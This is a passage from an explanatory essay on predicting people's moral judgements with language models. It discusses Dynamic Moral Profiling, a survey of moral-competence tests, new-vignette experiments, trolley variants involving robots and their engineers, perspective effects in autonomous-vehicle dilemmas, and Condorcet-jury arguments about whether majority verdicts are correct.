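The forecast of 45% gets the majority verdict wrong, but it is closer to the human split than the forecasts of 76% and 100%. A test that scored only majority verdicts would rank it below both.

To forecast 60%, a model has to estimate which considerations will decide the matter for readers, and for how many of them. Suppose half the readers think mainly about the author's children, and 80% of these accept the refusal. The other half think mainly about what siblings owe each other, and only 40% of them accept it. The overall share is then

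0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Now suppose a model knows exactly how each consideration affects the verdict, but bases 90% of its answers on the children. Its share is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

The model is 16 points off because it relies too heavily on one consideration.

Each dilemma received an average of 32 judgements, so even a correct forecast of 60% would typically differ from the recorded share by several points because of sampling error.

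### Giving the model people's values

Russo and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in the models' reasons. They used a language model to extract the values mentioned in human and model explanations, and grouped them into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and only 5.5% of people's. Part of this difference may come from vocabulary, since thousands of people wrote the human explanations and only ten models wrote the others.

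Their correction, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of values each time it answers. The researchers counted how often people mentioned each value across all the dilemmas, then adjusted these frequencies for each topic. For every human judgement on a dilemma, they used the frequencies for its topic to draw a random profile of values, weighted by importance. They then told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. The profiles contain no information about how people judged the dilemma.

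This reduced the average gap from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on divided dilemmas. The ten values the models mentioned most made up 51.3% of all mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles based on the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory brought no improvement, so the finer list of values seems to matter.

The 8-point figure is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers measured it on the same dilemmas they had used to choose the best setting for the correction. This setting controls how far the values for a topic can depart from the overall frequencies, and other settings gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points. On 300 new dilemmas, the correction reduced the gap from 24 points to 11, which is still much better than either of the simple strategies.

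The 5-point gap on divided dilemmas is surprisingly small, because even a model that answered 32 times with exactly the right probability for an even split would miss by about 7 points on average through chance alone. Averaging over repeated runs might explain the lower figure, but the experiment is worth repeating independently.

The correction also depends on human explanations, which supply the frequencies of the values. These explanations came from one English-speaking forum, so anyone predicting the spread of opinion in another community would first have to collect explanations from its members.

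## What a ready-made dilemma leaves out

Someone who posts about a conflict on Reddit has already picked out an episode that seems to raise a moral question, so even readers of a long post don't have to notice the conflict themselves. Trolley vignettes leave readers even less to find. A program that predicts verdicts on such cases well may do badly when nobody has prepared the case for it.

### Finding the relevant facts

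In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. They searched academic databases until July 2025, then followed citations until they found no new papers. Nearly half of the papers date from 2024. They left out some studies that dealt only with a model's alignment or its moral and cultural identity, so their counts don't cover all research on models and morality.

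| What the papers did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared answers with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Used artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
| Asked for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Tested consistency | 28 | 41% |
| Judged the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested how models weigh relevant features | 23 | 33% |
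| Used cases from real life | 14 | 20% |
| Tested whether models notice missing information | 3 | 4% |

Snoswell and colleagues define "moral sensitivity" as the ability to identify which facts of a situation matter morally. A third of the papers they surveyed tested this in some form, but some only indirectly, by changing a detail of a vignette and checking whether the answer changed. That shows whether a model responds to a feature that researchers have already presented to it. They counted only one paper that made models find the relevant facts in a stream of unsorted information, a 2021 study led by Hendrycks of programs that play text-based games.

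Snoswell and colleagues write that a tidy vignette does 99% of the work for the model. The number is figurative, but researchers can test the idea by hiding the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) did this in the second of two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, which shares three authors with the survey.

In both experiments, people and six language models did the same five tasks. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each vignette, participants and models had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach an overall judgement, and name any further information they would want. In each experiment, almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task. The researchers analysed these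 choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues had used to score kidney patients.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections, including Moral Stories, one of Delphi's sources. The second used 12 new vignettes based on unpublished stories about everyday life. GPT-4o rewrote these stories to remove morally loaded words, and a moral philosopher chose the final 12 from 30 candidates. The first task was to list the relevant features. The table converts the published scores for this task into the estimated share of comparisons in which the model's answer beat an ordinary person's. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

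| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new ones, three models were worse at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features they had listed and at reaching a clear conclusion. They did worse mainly in the early steps, which a ready-made dilemma makes easy.

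In both experiments, several people answered each vignette and the researchers compared the best human answer with each model's first answer. This made the comparison harder for the models, but it can't explain why they did worse in the second experiment, because the researchers did this in both. A more serious problem is that the new vignettes, unlike the published ones, hid the relevant features and could not have been in the models' training data. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test the same new stories with and without the irrelevant details. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on stories it had rewritten.

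The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, again the best one for each vignette. The philosophers' answers scored no better than ordinary people's on any task. Philosophers may have no special skill at these tasks, or the people comparing the answers may not have recognised it. On average, 73% of the judges of each pair agreed on the better answer, but with eight or nine judges per pair, coin tosses would produce majorities averaging about 64%.

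The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the rankings are probably out of date. The difference between the two experiments is still a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on vignettes would predict people's reactions to events that nobody has summarised for it.

### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

A vignette also has to specify whose conduct people are judging. The trolley survey by Awad and colleagues asked what a man should do, and the Moral Machine asked what a car should do. A survey could also ask about the engineers who decide in advance how the car will behave.

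In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) compared all three in an experiment with 1,002 US adults. In the scenario, a mine train without brakes will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stands at the switch, and in the second, an advanced repair robot does. The third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. The fourth also mentions the engineers, but asks what they should program the robot to do.

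| Whose conduct people judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly when the story didn't mention engineers, but approval was lower when it did. The largest gap was 13.4 percentage points, between the share who thought the robot should divert the train and the share who thought the engineers should program it to do so. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter rules once they can see human design behind a machine.

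The evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard is weaker when the comparison is with the repairman at the switch than when it is with the robot. Only one of the four differences between the repairman and the two versions with engineers was clearly significant, and that was in how many people called diverting permissible for the programmed robot.

Most participants favoured diverting the train in every version, so ignoring who was at the switch wouldn't affect a prediction of the majority verdict, but it could make a prediction of the response distribution wrong by up to 13 points. The choice between the two questions also mattered, as it did in earlier studies of wording. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that the train should be diverted but that this was impermissible, and 43 said that diverting it was permissible but shouldn't happen.

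Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the lower approval. People may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but not as a standing rule, which is what a program creates. Or they may object to letting a machine make the decision at all. Participants' written explanations, which a language model sorted by theme, offer a little evidence. The objection that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the robot, 12.4% when the story mentioned its engineers, and 5.6% when people judged the engineers. Approval of the engineers was low even though few people judging them raised this objection, which fits the first reason better. But the analysis was exploratory, and people's explanations may not show what influenced them.

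The similar verdicts for the repairman and the robot may not extend to other dilemmas. In earlier research that Chen and Xie review, more people thought a robot should sacrifice someone as a means to save others than thought a human should. In studies about sharing scarce resources, people were more likely to want an AI system than a human to put fairness ahead of total welfare. A model trained on judgements about people could therefore predict judgements about machines well in the switch case but badly in the footbridge case.

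### Imagining oneself in the car

Respondents' answers also depend on whose position they imagine themselves in. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) tested this in seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine. Participants chose whether a self-driving car should kill its passengers or pedestrians while imagining they were a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In most of the studies, the researchers also gave some participants only five seconds to answer.

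In the last study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each judged the same 28 dilemmas from all three positions. The table shows how often they sacrificed the pedestrians.

| Imagined position | Up to 60 seconds to answer | Under 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 43.1% | 32.1% |
| Observer | 49.6% | 38.8% |
| Passenger | 57.9% | 54.9% |

Most choices favoured the pedestrians when participants imagined being one, and the passengers when they imagined being in the car. Each person answered from every position, so differences between groups can't explain the shift. A predictor trained on someone's choices as an observer would still need information about how much those choices change when the person imagines being at risk.

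The effect was less consistent in the six online studies. It was not significant in two of them, but it was significant when the researchers pooled all six. The pooled difference came mainly from participants who had to answer quickly. Those with more time chose similarly from all three positions, unlike the laboratory participants.

Time pressure had a more consistent effect, making people sacrifice the pedestrians less often. Frank and colleagues interpret this as a shift from counting lives to following a rule against harming innocent pedestrians. Their simplest dilemma doesn't support this interpretation, because it has one person on each side, so counting lives favours neither.

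Two of the online studies show how a drawing can convey something its designers did not intend. In one, the researchers moved the passenger from the front seat to the back. The car drove itself in both versions and had no steering wheel, so the seat should not have mattered. But among participants who imagined being the passenger, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18.4% to 44.9%. Frank and colleagues think people held a passenger in the "driver's" seat partly responsible.

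In the other study, people were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who crossed normally. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suspect that participants thought the red light was for the car. When the researchers made the picture clearer for the laboratory study, crossing on red multiplied a pedestrian's odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. A choice model fitted to responses to the first picture would have given illegal crossing a weight with the wrong sign, and the model's fit would not have revealed the mistake.

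### What is right, what people do and what a model would do

The question matters as much when researchers ask a language model. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on stories in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, each at four levels of severity. The mildest fraud was adding $20 to an expense claim, and the worst was adding $20,000 to a travel budget. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. For each combination, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

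On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time to the first and third questions, but only about half the time to the second. When asked about people, they were much less likely to answer "yes" if the offender was a friend or relative, and their explanations mentioned loyalty more often. The relationship made far less difference to their answers about what is right or what they themselves would do.

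A researcher who used a model's answer about what is right to forecast how witnesses behave would therefore predict far too many reports. Tassy and colleagues found that people also give different answers when asked what is right and what they would do, but models don't necessarily reproduce that gap. A language model doesn't witness burglaries, so its answer to "Do you report it?" shows what text it produces when addressed as "you". That answer may not predict what the model would do if it came across evidence of a crime during a task.

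The paper checks the models' predictions against the answers of four human annotators, who judged 80 cases and all agreed on 61% of them. The models' predictions of what people do correlated strongly with these answers, but the average error was large (22.7 percentage points in the main text, 25.4 in the appendix). Claude 3.5 Haiku's ranking of the cases was closest to the annotators', with a rank correlation of 0.976, but it had the largest average error, 38.9 points.

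Even a perfect score on this check would not have shown that the models can predict behaviour because, according to the paper, the annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, while the models predicted whether people *do* report it. The paper also describes the annotators inconsistently, first as hired and elsewhere as members of the research team. Its limitations section acknowledges that the study can't show how accurately the models predict real behaviour.

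### When agreement might be evidence

Kilov and colleagues compare a program that could perfectly predict people's moral judgements to one that perfectly predicts their answers to mathematical questions. The mathematical program would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. A proof can expose such a mistake, but for moral questions, some have hoped that agreement among many people could itself show which verdict is correct.

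In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) set out this argument before criticising it. The argument relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each judge is more likely than not to be right, and the judges err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one judge. As the number of judges grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

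With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the judge who is wrong, so the probability is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The majority is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for each judge. With 101 judges, the figure is about 98%.

The same calculation works against judges who are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, the probability is

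0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

The majority is now less reliable than a single judge, and with 101 judges it is right only about 2% of the time.

This kind of reasoning works well in image recognition. Many people label clear photographs, mostly correctly, and a program trained on those labels can learn to recognise faces in photographs too blurred for people to identify. By analogy, a program could learn from people's moral judgements about clear cases and then judge hard cases better than people do. Delphi fits this plan better than the Moral Machine because its training examples are mostly uncontroversial. Schuster and Kilov point out that the Moral Machine's dilemmas are not easy cases that people can be expected to judge reliably, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a program trained on them.

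The size of a majority can't show whether people are reliable. Suppose that 51% of 70,000 independent judges say that the bystander should push the large person off the footbridge. This result suggests that each judge has a 51% chance of being right if pushing is right, and a 49% chance if it is wrong. By the theorem, the majority in a group this large would almost certainly be right in the first case and wrong in the second, but the votes are the same in both. A larger majority has the same problem, since 81% agreement could mean that judges are right 81% or 19% of the time.

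The argument therefore depends on some other reason to believe that people judge better than chance. The theorem adds most confidence on questions like whether it is wrong to kick a dog, where few would deny that people do judge better than chance and hardly anyone needs the added confidence. In the footbridge case, anyone who rejects the majority's verdict can also reject the assumption that most people get such cases right.

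### Shared errors and reasonable disagreement

Independence is also hard to defend. If three judges all copy the same source, their majority is right exactly as often as that source. People who grew up in the same culture don't literally copy each other, but they may share mistakes. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth and therefore wrongly approves of endangering old people to protect the young. They don't claim that this preference is wrong, only that someone could reasonably think so. Collecting more answers from that society would reduce random errors but not this one. Talat and colleagues make a similar point with the majorities that once supported slavery.

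Researchers can check an image-recognition program's answers, but a contested moral case has no agreed answer to test a program against. This difference weakens a possible defence of the argument, that image recognition works even though its programs also inherit shared errors from human labels. Schuster and Kilov give the example of a program trained on many photographs of Barack Obama and few of Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister. Tests on photographs of known people would show that it recognises Obama even when he is blurred and fails to recognise Rudd even when he is in focus. A program could be as reliable on a contested moral case as this one is on Obama, or as unreliable as it is on Rudd, and researchers could not test which.

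This is a strong objection to trusting a program on cases like the footbridge. It is weaker for a new case that closely resembles ones on which nearly everyone agrees after careful thought, because that agreement is at least some evidence. It is hard to say how close the resemblance has to be.

Snoswell and colleagues go further and reject the search for a single correct answer in most complex cases, because reasonable people can disagree about them. They add that combining people's judgements can produce an inconsistent set. For example, suppose three people judge the loop case, where the trolley has to hit the man on the side track to be stopped:

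| | Hitting him is intended | Intended harm is always wrong | Diverting is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority answers are inconsistent with one another, even though each person's answers are consistent. One majority thinks that the harm is intended, a different majority thinks that intended harm is always wrong, and a third thinks that diverting the trolley is not wrong. A predictor could forecast all three majority answers correctly, but together they would not form a coherent view that could be attributed to the crowd.

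Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a model is reasonable instead of whether it agrees with a reference answer. A reasonable model would give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. This test would allow for disagreement, but someone would still have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and people may disagree about that too.

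### Legitimacy without a correct answer

Researchers who collect moral judgements on a large scale tend to present their work as a way to give the public a say, and most don't claim that the majority is correct. People accept election results they dislike because they accept the procedure, and they might accept a machine's decisions for the same reason, even if they thought some were wrong.

Schuster and Kilov argue that collecting judgements isn't enough like an election for this to work. They compare two ways to decide whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people can debate a stated policy, and they know what a "yes" vote means. If they instead judge many invented patients and a program learns a rule from their answers, nobody can debate the rule beforehand. Participants also can't tell how their answers affected the rule,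 even after the program is in use. Voting methods designed to combine people's preferences don't remove this problem, because people still judge individual cases instead of choosing a policy.

Schuster and Kilov also say that people might never have agreed to making such decisions this way. This objection is weaker than their point about debate, since some people would probably object to any procedure. But the point about debate applies mainly to programs whose output settles the matter. If a hospital published predicted or surveyed opinions as one contribution to a public debate about its policy, people could still argue about the policy before the hospital adopted it.

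One proposed alternative is to treat machines more like unelected officials. People often accept such officials' decisions because elected bodies oversee their work and because they can give reasons that others can challenge. A machine's stated reasons would have to be the ones that led to its decision. None of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict.
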